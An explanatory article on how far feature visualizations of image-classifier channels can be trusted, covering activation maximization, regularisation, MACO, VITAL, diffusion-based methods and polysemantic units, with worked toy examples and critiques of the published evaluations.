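# How far feature visualizations can be trusted as explanations of what a neural network channel responds to

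## What is a feature visualization, and what is it supposed to explain?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimised to make one chosen part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers mostly make these images for networks that classify photographs. If the image is full of fur, the obvious inference is that the chosen part detects fur. Much of what people believe about the insides of image classifiers rests on such inferences, which can go wrong in several separate ways.

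### Units, channels and activations

Most of the classic evidence comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Like other convolutional networks, it passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the results.

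Suppose a 3×3 filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and +1 in its right column. The image is 5×5 pixels, with grey values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its two left columns are black and its three right columns are white. The filter fits at nine positions, in three rows of three. At the first two positions in each row, the −1 weights are over black pixels and the +1 weights are over white ones, so the weighted sum is 3. At the third position, both are over white pixels, so the sum is 0.

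Each of those numbers is an activation, the number a unit outputs for a given input. A unit is any part of a network whose response someone wants to study. It may be a neuron (one filter at one position), a channel (one filter at all positions) or a direction (a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer). Researchers usually average a channel's activations over all positions to get a single number, which here is 2.

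We can see directly from its weights that this filter detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. If we mirror the image, the 3s become −3s, which most convolutional networks replace with 0. Filters in deeper layers take their input from the many channels in the previous layer rather than from pixels, so their weights can't be read as a picture. Feature visualization is an attempt to produce a picture of what they respond to.

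### From noise to image

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image $x$. The image wanted is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the input for which $f$ is largest. The name for this search is activation maximization. For a deep network nobody can solve it exactly, so the usual approach is to start somewhere and climb:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla f(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ measures how fast the activation would rise if a pixel value increased slightly, separately for each pixel value. The step size $\eta$ controls how much the image changes at each step.

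We can apply the rule to a single neuron with the toy filter, starting from nine mid-grey pixels of 0.5 each, which give an activation of 0. Because the filter acts directly on pixels, the gradient is just its weights, ignoring the cut-off at zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step darkens the three left pixels by 0.1, brightens the three right pixels by 0.1 and raises the activation by 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white and the activation is 3. The pixels can go no further, and the finished image is a picture of the filter. Without a limit on pixel values, doubling every value would double the activation, so there would be no best image.

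With a deep unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program has to recompute it at every step. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows such a run for unit 11 of mixed4a, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1. The program starts with an image of random noise, feeds it through the network, reads off the unit's activation, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights, but here the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the image slightly. It then repeats the process with the altered image. Their standard setting was 2,560 rounds with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the size of its steps, at a learning rate of 0.05.

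Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore add regularisation, which constrains the image to look less like noise.

Researchers also choose what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used whole channels, but the same method works for a single neuron, a layer or an output class. For classes, they preferred to maximise the raw score rather than the final probability. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, and an image that does this may not look much like the class.

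### Where the method came from

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to see what units beyond the first layer compute. The simple option was to collect dataset examples, which are real images that activate a unit strongly. But they noted that it is unclear how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and that perhaps only part of each image produced the activation, which is hard to identify by inspection. So they searched among all inputs of a fixed overall size, not just existing images. This fixed size, or norm, plays the same role as the brightness ceiling in the toy example. They reasoned that a pattern that maximizes a unit's activation could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

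They tried this on small networks trained without labels on 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the optimization from nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a unit's activation need not have a single maximum. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they were made for.

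In the same report, Erhan and colleagues found that the search no longer settled on one answer when they increased the patch width from 12 to 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple, and thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit as images grew. InceptionV1's input images are much larger, at 224 pixels wide.

Researchers kept using the method anyway, and the pictures got much better. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to convolutional classifiers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) combined several new kinds of regularisation because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. DeepDream, which Google researchers released in 2015, applied the same method to whole layers. Olah, Mordvintsev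 and Schubert then published a visualization of every channel in InceptionV1. From the early layers to the late ones, the images progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented this sequence as the network gradually building up abstractions.

The core method has hardly changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the update rule above for 1,000 steps to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches.

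### Photographs and attribution maps

The two alternatives to feature visualization are dataset examples and attribution maps. An attribution map marks which parts of a given input mattered for a response. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), attribution concerns the response to an individual image, while feature visualization is meant to explain what a unit is sensitive to in general.

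Channel 379 of layer mixed3b in InceptionV1 (3b:379) is a good example of the difference because Cammarata and colleagues studied it at length in *Curve Detectors*. Its feature visualization is a curve at a particular angle. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who saw only dataset examples might conclude that it detects clocks. Attribution on those photographs traces the response to the curves in them.

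Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that photographs have one advantage over optimised images, which is that a researcher can look at examples that activate a channel fully, moderately or barely, whereas optimisation generally produces only one extreme. But a dataset contains only what somebody photographed, in combinations that happen to occur in the world. An attribution map applies only to one image, and it marks a place in that image without showing whether the channel responded to the colour, the outline or the texture there.

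### The claim of 2017, and its caveats

Photographs are easy to collect and optimisation is hard to get right, so a synthetic image needs to show something that photographs don't. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

Because dogs' eyes appear on dogs' faces, a channel that responds to eyes alone will have dog faces among its dataset examples, and so will a channel that responds to whole faces. Optimising for activation doesn't favour drawing a face around an eye unless the face also raises the activation. In its case for curve detectors, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that the procedure added everything in the finished image to make the neuron fire more, and that this establishes a causal link.

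This is close to true as a description of the optimisation, although regularisation and the random starting point also affect the image. But showing that a pattern can increase a channel's activation in an image made for that purpose does not show that the same pattern does so in an ordinary photograph. In 2017 the support for the claim was a side-by-side comparison of photographs and synthetic images for a handful of neurons. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the claim eight years later in nearly the same words, as a premise they do not test.

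The 2017 article warns that even a genuine visualization can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to. For example, the plain visualization of unit 143 of mixed4a has two eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the optimiser was forced to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. The photographs that activate the unit include a spoon of about the right colour and texture. The article also concedes that the most photorealistic images come from regularisation that relies on a model of real pictures, so it may be unclear what came from the network. It adds that some neurons respond to strange mixtures of things. It concludes that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and should be used alongside other tools.

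A year later they added the reservation that the 2017 work had been "missing something important", namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice (Google's post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018). Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same point more strongly in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that pictures of single units encourage people to assume that the unit handles a neat part of the task and that its behaviour is typical of the network's. Both assumptions could be false even if the channel's picture is flawless. They also worry that people take the picture to be representative of what the unit does.

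### Four things that "trust" can mean

Arguments about whether a unit "really" detects something often mix several claims. Cammarata and colleagues noticed this with curve detectors, and argued separately that curves cause the response, that the units respond to a wide range of curves, and that the units have no secondary function. For feature visualizations in general, it helps to separate four claims.

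The weakest claim is that the image activates the channel. This can be checked with one pass through the network, and it is nearly always true because the image was optimised for high activation. Erhan and colleagues' check is somewhat stricter, since it requires the pattern to activate this unit more than the others.

A stronger claim is that the image lets a person predict how the channel will respond to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a forced choice. People study some reference images for a channel, then pick which of two unfamiliar photographs activates it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. An image can activate a channel strongly without helping people make this prediction. Leavitt and Morcos relay an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which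 a unit responds to visual static by measuring how probable an image is as static, with every pixel scattered around mid-grey. The most probable image is then a plain grey square, and the optimiser will find it. Nobody who had seen only that square would guess that the unit responds to static.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that feature visualizations show what causes a channel to respond. A person can predict responses without knowing their cause. Someone who believes that 3b:379 detects clocks will predict its responses well for photographs of round clocks, but not for a square digital one. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that anyone who knows the cause of a response should be able to predict the effect of interfering with it, for instance by covering a dog's head with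 a grey patch.

The most demanding claim is that the image shows everything the channel responds to. This can be false even when the image shows a real cause, because a polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. The image can also miss things that activate the channel only weakly. Channel 3b:379 fires in just 11% of cases across the dataset, usually very weakly, and the photographs that most resemble its visualization are among the rare ones that activate it strongly. Cammarata and colleagues point out that a neuron could respond only weakly to a second class of stimulus. A search for the maximum activation would not be expected to find that class. They conclude that any second function of this channel would have to be rare, but they had to examine photographs at every level of activation to reach that conclusion.

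## How much of the picture comes from the method rather than the network?

An unconstrained search for an image that activates a channel usually produces noise. Legible feature visualizations therefore depend on constraints that someone chose, and each kind of constraint affects the image differently.

### Why the search produces noise

*Feature Visualization* compares this noise, a fine speckle that does not occur in photographs, to optical illusions. If the program runs long enough, some of what the unit really detects also appears, but the speckle dominates the image.

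The checkerboard patterns in feature visualizations come partly from the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many layers skip every second position or keep a single value from each small block, so some pixels take part in more calculations than their neighbours. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which builds up in the image because the program adds the gradient at every step.

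Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not regard this as a full explanation. They also linked the speckle to adversarial examples, which are images altered too faintly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Zhu and Cangelosi point to earlier evidence that networks can classify well using fine patterns that people can't recognise. If a unit uses such patterns in photographs, removing them from its visualization makes the picture easier to read but less complete.

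Early layers seem to need less regularisation, and the choice of regulariser matters more as units get deeper. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied a naive version of its method, without the full set of regularisers, to early layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results looked much like the classic pictures from classifiers.

### Penalties, shifts and rotations

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for roughness:

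$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[f(x) - \lambda R(x)].$$

Here $R(x)$ measures how rough the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily roughness is penalized. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, but this penalizes edges as well as noise.

The edge filter from earlier has weights of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. On a 3×3 image that brightens by $d$ from left to right, its activation is $3d$. The total variation is also $3d$, because each of the three rows brightens by $d$. The program therefore maximises $3d(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best image is a full black-to-white edge. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best image is flat grey, although the filter hasn't changed.

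Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the penalty $R(x)$ as a hidden assumption about images. Maximising $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ selects the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{f(x)}e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The second factor doesn't depend on the network. When $R$ is total variation, including this factor amounts to assuming that smooth images are more common, which can make a visualization look smoother than the unit requires.

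Random transformations suppress speckle, which tends to activate a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid. Before each step of the 2017 recipe, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes could build up. The transformations therefore also hinder real patterns that the unit recognises only at one exact size or angle.

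The random transformations that make the images readable can greatly reduce activation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect for class scores in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The standard method reached a score of 12.4 without the transformations and only 3.2 with them, so the readable images were far below the maximum.

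### Waves instead of pixels

The 2017 method also changed what the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they lie). If a white dot moves across a black background, the magnitudes stay the same and only the phases change.

In Fourier space, the program adjusts the waves that make up the image, scaled so that broad waves change more easily than fine ones. This doesn't alter which images activate the unit most, but it can alter which of many local maxima the program reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the method simply reached the same images faster or was another form of regularisation. The optimisation kept improving slowly as they multiplied the number of steps, so the finished picture also depends on when the program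 stops.

Fel and colleagues found that this approach breaks down in deeper networks. They averaged the strength of the waves in a vision transformer's visualizations for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The fine waves were much stronger than in the photographs. They hadn't seen this in older networks such as VGG.

Their remedy, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and leaves only the phases free:

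$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}).$$

Here $r$ holds the average magnitude of each wave across a set of photographs, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to make an image. MACO leaves the phases free to vary because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It needs no roughness penalty and only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

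The constraint gives every MACO image the same mixture of broad and fine waves, whatever the unit. MACO therefore can't produce the image that a unit responds to most if that image is a plain grey field or perfectly regular stripes. The constraint also doesn't guarantee realism, because random phases combined with the same magnitudes satisfy it perfectly and give cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO as a standard tool, overstates the constraint's effect when it describes it as ensuring that images stay within the natural image distribution.

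Fel and colleagues found a trade-off between class score and realism within their own method, MACO. Removing the random crops and then the added noise raised the FlexiViT class score from about 5 to 8.2 and then 11.7, and made the images look less like photographs. But full MACO images were more realistic than standard Fourier images with transformations and also had higher scores.

They then tested MACO on 174 people in September 2023. Participants saw visualizations of a class unit, such as the one for broccoli, and two copies of a photograph with a square covering different parts. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. MACO images helped significantly more than standard Fourier images, which were not significantly better than no images. Since these were class units, anyone who recognised broccoli in the visualization could rely on what they already knew about broccoli.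 The result is therefore good evidence that MACO images are easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that they show what the network uses.

Fel and colleagues themselves warn that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. They add that if a network has learned to rely on a spurious feature, an informative picture of that feature may need a different mix of spatial frequencies from the one found in photographs.

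The strongest constraints come from generative models, networks trained to produce realistic pictures. The program adjusts the generator's input until the picture it produces activates the unit. But a generator reproduces the regularities of its training pictures. If it always draws eyes inside faces, the visualization of an eye detector will contain a face. This undoes the main advantage claimed for optimization over photographs, that it leaves out things that merely accompany whatever activates the unit.

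### One neuron, a whole channel or a class

The choice of what to maximise also changes the picture. Suppose the edge filter now slides across an image nine pixels wide, so it fits at seven positions in each row. The program maximises one neuron by drawing one edge and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Maximising the channel means raising its average activation over all seven positions. One black-to-white edge in the middle gives an activation of 3 at two positions and 0 at the others, for an average of about 0.86. Stripes of two black columns, two white, two black and three white give a 3 at four positions, for an average of about 1.71. Because of the averaging, the best image for the channel is striped, even though the filter only detects edges.

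Many classifiers also compute class scores from averages over positions, which can make whole objects repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi found clusters of repeated ladybirds or butterflies in class images from MobileNet, a small classifier, and took them as a sign that the network relies heavily on local features. That may be true, but averaging favours repetition either way.

### VITAL: matching photographs instead of maximising

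*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs.

For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. The program records each channel's activations at every position in several layers. For each photograph, it sorts these values from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists across the 50 photographs. It assigns the averaged values as targets to positions in the synthetic image by rank.

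Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the averaged list from the photographs is 0, 0, 0.3 and 2.0. The position with 0.9 gets the target 2.0, the one with 0.5 gets 0.3, and the other two get 0. The mean squared difference between the activations and their targets is 0.325. The program changes the image to reduce this difference across all the channels, along with small penalties on roughness and the overall size of the pixel values.

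Matching distributions discourages tiling, since a channel that is highly active everywhere would not match the photographs. But it ignores position, so high activations can move to another part of the image without affecting the distribution. Görgün and colleagues report that local details get lost, which can produce unrealistic structure, as in their image of a Persian cat. They also report that complex scenes, such as ambulances, are hard to interpret.

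An inner unit has no class label, so the program cuts training photographs into patches and takes the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. These patches may share irrelevant background. For example, many patches that activate a unit for birds' beaks might contain grass. To remove such background, the program multiplies every activation by a relevance score before matching. An attribution method computes this score by estimating how much the activation contributed to the unit's response.

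Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, with the standard Fourier method, and with DeepInversion, an older method that maximises the class score while matching summary statistics of the network's activations. They used each method to make three images per ImageNet class for ResNet50, a classifier from 2015. They checked whether ResNet50 assigned each image to the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, did too. They also computed FID, a distance between two sets of images in a network's internal representation.

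| Images | ResNet50 assigns intended class | CLIP assigns intended class | Intended class in CLIP's top five | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 92.2% | – |

ResNet50 classifies most images made to maximise one of its class scores as something else, because raising one score doesn't keep the others low. In one example, it gave a MACO image for "Maltese dog" a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef.

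The 99.9% for VITAL is less impressive than it looks. ResNet50 computes its class scores from each channel's average over positions in the last block of layers. An image whose channel distributions there match those of the reference photographs also matches their averages, so it will get roughly the scores that the photographs get on average. The FID results have the same weakness because they use the same averages. CLIP provides a fairer test because it wasn't used to make the images.

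The low figures for MACO should also be treated with some caution. When Fel and colleagues made MACO images for ResNetV2, a network related to ResNet50, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of them. The two teams used different networks and image sizes. When Görgün and colleagues enlarged the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%. Results this sensitive to settings are a poor basis for ranking methods, especially when the developers of a rival method choose the settings.

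### Is a clearer picture a more faithful one?

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge the images. In one part, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each visualization fitted it. In another, they rated how well the visualization of an inner unit matched image crops that activate it strongly. In the last part, they described a class visualization in their own words, and the researchers used a text encoder to measure how close the description was to the class name.

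VITAL did best in all three tasks. The team reports that it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the rating tasks, and that its median similarity in the description task was more than 0.2 higher. These results are strong evidence that people find VITAL's images easier to understand, but they don't establish the paper's further conclusion that the images "better capture the unique information encoded by each neuron".

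The part of the study on inner units comes closest to testing this, but it is partly circular. Participants compared the visualizations with image crops that strongly activate the unit. VITAL had used patches of this kind as references, while MACO had no access to them. Some of the likeness in VITAL's visualizations therefore came from the photographs, and a high rating doesn't show how much came from the network.

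When VITAL visualizes a class, the choice of class unit hardly affects the picture. In ResNet50, VITAL compares activations only up to the last block, before the class unit's weights are applied. If someone replaced the weights of the "tiger" unit with those of the "broccoli" unit, VITAL would still produce the same tiger, because the label determines which photographs it uses. The picture may reflect how the layers represent tigers, but not what the unit does with that representation.

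One of the team's experiments shows how much the picture depends on the reference photographs. The team mixed 5, 10 and 20 photographs from outside the class into the reference set without changing the network. CLIP's recognition rate dropped from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet50's accuracy never fell below 99.8%. The reference photographs can therefore change a picture a great deal without affecting ResNet50's accuracy, the most obvious check on it.

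Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that legibility and faithfulness conflict in the class images. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and its colour with relevance weighting, and the whole mushroom without it. They think the weighted version is closer to the network's reasoning but the unweighted one is easier for people to interpret. The class results in the table come from the unweighted version.

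The evidence that VITAL images activate inner units is better. Across 90 units in ResNet50, the team compared each method's images with the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. A randomly chosen VITAL image has about a 56% chance of activating the unit more than a random one of these photographs, compared with 31% for Fourier images and 26% for MACO images. The Fourier and MACO runs were supposed to maximise activation but evidently stopped well short of the maximum.

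The team also ran a covered-photograph test with 42 people. For nine inner units, participants answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier images. These scores are hard to interpret because the team reports no result for people who saw no visualization. In a pilot for their study, Fel and colleagues found that people without visualizations could be right 83% of the time, because a square that covers only background makes the answer obvious.

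### Diffusion models as priors

Several newer methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes one such model, Stable Diffusion, produce images that activate the chosen units. This restricts the picture to what a prompt can describe. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on an inner feature, the activation reached only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. They tested only one feature and had developed a competing method, but it is plausible that many inner features have no short verbal description.

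Their own method, EnergyDPS, does without prompts. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the diffusion model produces image $x$, and $s(x)$ the unit's activation. They look for a distribution $q$ that reaches a required average activation while staying as close as possible to $p$. If closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the solution is

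$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to activation. In practice, the program predicts the finished image at each denoising step, calculates how to raise the unit's activation there, and nudges the unfinished image in that direction.

Suppose that 90% of a diffusion model's images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With $\beta = 1$, these shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With $\beta = 2$, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. But a kind of image that the model never produces has a share of zero for any $\beta$, however strongly it would activate the unit.

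Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from DINOv3, a 2025 image model. The features came from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active directions, each meant to carry one concept. They tuned every method to reach a similar activation, so that none could produce clearer pictures just by activating the features less. Four people and two AI models then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. All six gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, but the size of the gap varied. One person's averages were 2.90 and 2.77, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

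Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most. But in their framework, faithfulness means only high average activation and interpretability means closeness to natural images, so an image could score well on both and still contain things that have nothing to do with the unit.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The score on an automatic measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they took as a sign that a narrow prior distorts explanations. But 0.48 is higher than MACO's 0.42. A model trained only on faces is unlikely to explain 100 randomly chosen features better than MACO does, so the measure probably gives good-looking pictures high scores whether or not they are accurate. Zhou and colleagues accept that even a broad prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that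 the network relies on.

Another experiment used the same diffusion model but also steered the images towards a fixed text description. Over four images, the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed substantially, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore activate the same feature about equally, and here the added text determined which one appeared.

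## Can a few images stand for everything a channel responds to?

Even an accurate feature visualization can leave out other things that activate the channel, whether strongly or only moderately.

### Two peaks and one picture

Suppose a channel's activation peaks at 10 for cat faces and at 9 for car fronts, but is only 3 for an image halfway between the two. Activation maximization starts from noise and changes the image in small steps that raise the activation. It produces a cat face if the noise is slightly more like a cat, and a car front if the noise is slightly more like a car. Once it reaches the car front, it stops there because any small step towards a cat would lower the activation. Both images accurately show something the channel responds to, but someone who sees only one won't know that the channel also responds to the other.

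Running the optimization more times may not reveal everything a channel responds to. If 95% of random starts lead to an image of a cat, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all produce cats. So there could still be a second peak even when many runs agree, as most of Erhan and colleagues' did in 2009.

A run can also blend the two, with one region of the image becoming more like a cat and another more like a car, so that whiskers appear beside a headlight. The viewer then can't tell whether the channel responds only to both together or to either alone.

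The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimise several images at once and penalise them for resembling each other:

$$\sum_a f(x_a) - \lambda \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sim}(x_a, x_b).$$

Suppose the similarity in the example is 1 for two cat faces and 0.2 for a cat and a car. Without the penalty, two cats score 20 and a cat with a car scores 19, so two cats are the best pair. With $\lambda = 2$, two cats score 18 and a cat with a car scores 18.6, so the car appears.

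Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measure the similarity between images using an idea from programs that imitate painting styles. For each image, they take every pair of channels in a layer, multiply the two activations at each position and add up the products. The resulting table records which channels are active together, but not where in the image. They compare the tables of different images.

With this diversity term, the visualizations of unit 9 in InceptionV1's layer mixed5a show several kinds of ball, and those of unit 97 in mixed4a show four different curvy patterns. The example of cats and cars is based on unit 55 of mixed4e, whose diverse images show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues returned to this unit in 2020 and described it as responding to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Its visualizations contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they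 argued that it doesn't detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. The two descriptions don't quite match, which is a reason to doubt that either is complete.

Unit 55 is polysemantic because it responds to unrelated things. The ball detector is only multifaceted, because one word covers everything in its pictures. Olah and colleagues found a more elaborate multifaceted unit by tracing the weights of a dog-head detector. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to both. The weights explain why that unit has two facets, whereas pictures alone would only show that it does.

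The 2017 article acknowledges that a diversity term has its own problems. The term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, to make the images differ. In the invented example, suppose the program can draw an odd-looking cat face that still reaches 9.5 and has a similarity of only 0.3 to the first cat. That pair scores 18.9, and the car is left out again. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For example, a person might want the ball detector's images to separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls, but they don't do so neatly.

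### Letting photographs choose the starting points

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) kept the ordinary objective but changed the image from which each optimization run starts. They worked with CaffeNet, a close relative of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. For a class unit, they recorded 4,096 activations from a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. They used these activations to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a run from each blurry average.

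For the "grocery store" unit, the runs produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For each unit inside the network, they clustered the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that activated it most. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers and increasingly different ones from the third layer on, but they picked the published examples by hand.

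They also tested whether runs blend facets. They made a series of mixtures of two photographs from different clusters, such as a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and a distant group of ostriches on a grassy plain. Runs that started from the mixtures usually ended with one kind of picture or the other rather than a hybrid. This fits the idea of separate peaks with a dip between them.

But the starting image doesn't always decide the outcome. When Nguyen and colleagues started from an image of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the result was a whole pepper. They suggested that the network might never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or that a wider range of starting points might lead to whole peppers. The resulting image doesn't show which explanation is right, so the missing facet could reflect either what the network learned or a failure of the search.

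Deeper inside the network, the runs were harder to interpret. For one hidden unit, starting images that resembled a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. Another unit's picture combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect "something underwater", or the clusters may have mixed several things. Nguyen and colleagues tried two attribution methods but couldn't determine which.

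The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Ten clusters give ten starting points whether the unit has two facets or fifty, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many facets the unit has. Clustering also can't provide a starting point for anything missing from the dataset. *Feature Visualization* judged this method only a limited success. It did say that dataset-based methods can separate facets more naturally than a diversity term, but that they may be less help in predicting responses to different data.

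### Most responses are not extreme

Suppose that furry legs also activate the invented channel, at 7. If legs form a peak of their own, a run can find them, but only from a nearby start. The diversity term doesn't help much. With three images, $\lambda = 2$ and a similarity of 0.2 between different kinds of things, two cats and a car score 26.2, while a cat, a car and a pair of legs score 24.8, so the third image will be another cat.

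Feature visualization can miss something a channel responds to strongly if that response isn't a local peak. Suppose plain fur gives an activation of 7, and adding eyes and whiskers raises it to 10. Then no optimization run will stop at plain fur, wherever it starts, because adding a face would increase the activation further. If a dataset has 20 photographs of cat faces and 600 of fur without a face, nearly all of the channel's substantial responses are to plain fur, which never appears by itself in a visualization.

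How much this matters depends on what causes the moderate responses. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, it seems to matter little. Olah and colleagues report that photographs with moderate activations mostly contain imperfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle. The visualization shows a cleaner version of the same thing. For a polysemantic unit, the moderate responses may be to something different. There are also formal limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's maximum about the rest of its range.

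Looking at photographs from across a channel's whole activation range shows more of what it responds to, though still not everything. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range from zero to each feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. The hundred photographs with the highest activations might all fall in the top interval.

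An optimised image can also activate a channel far more strongly than normal operation does. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports an activation of 14.3 for the optimised image of one raw channel in Stable Diffusion, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. Even 70% of that maximum would be about twice the top of the normal range. For another channel, the figures were 11.7 and 2.5 to 3.5. Neither set of images made clear what its channel responds to. The first mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the second had butterfly shapes at one stage of image generation but noise at the other two. A higher activation therefore doesn't guarantee that an image better represents what the channel normally responds to.

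### Why unrelated things share a channel

Olah and colleagues traced a car feature through InceptionV1's weights. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, which has no equivalent car detector, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A layer of $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, there is some interference between the features.

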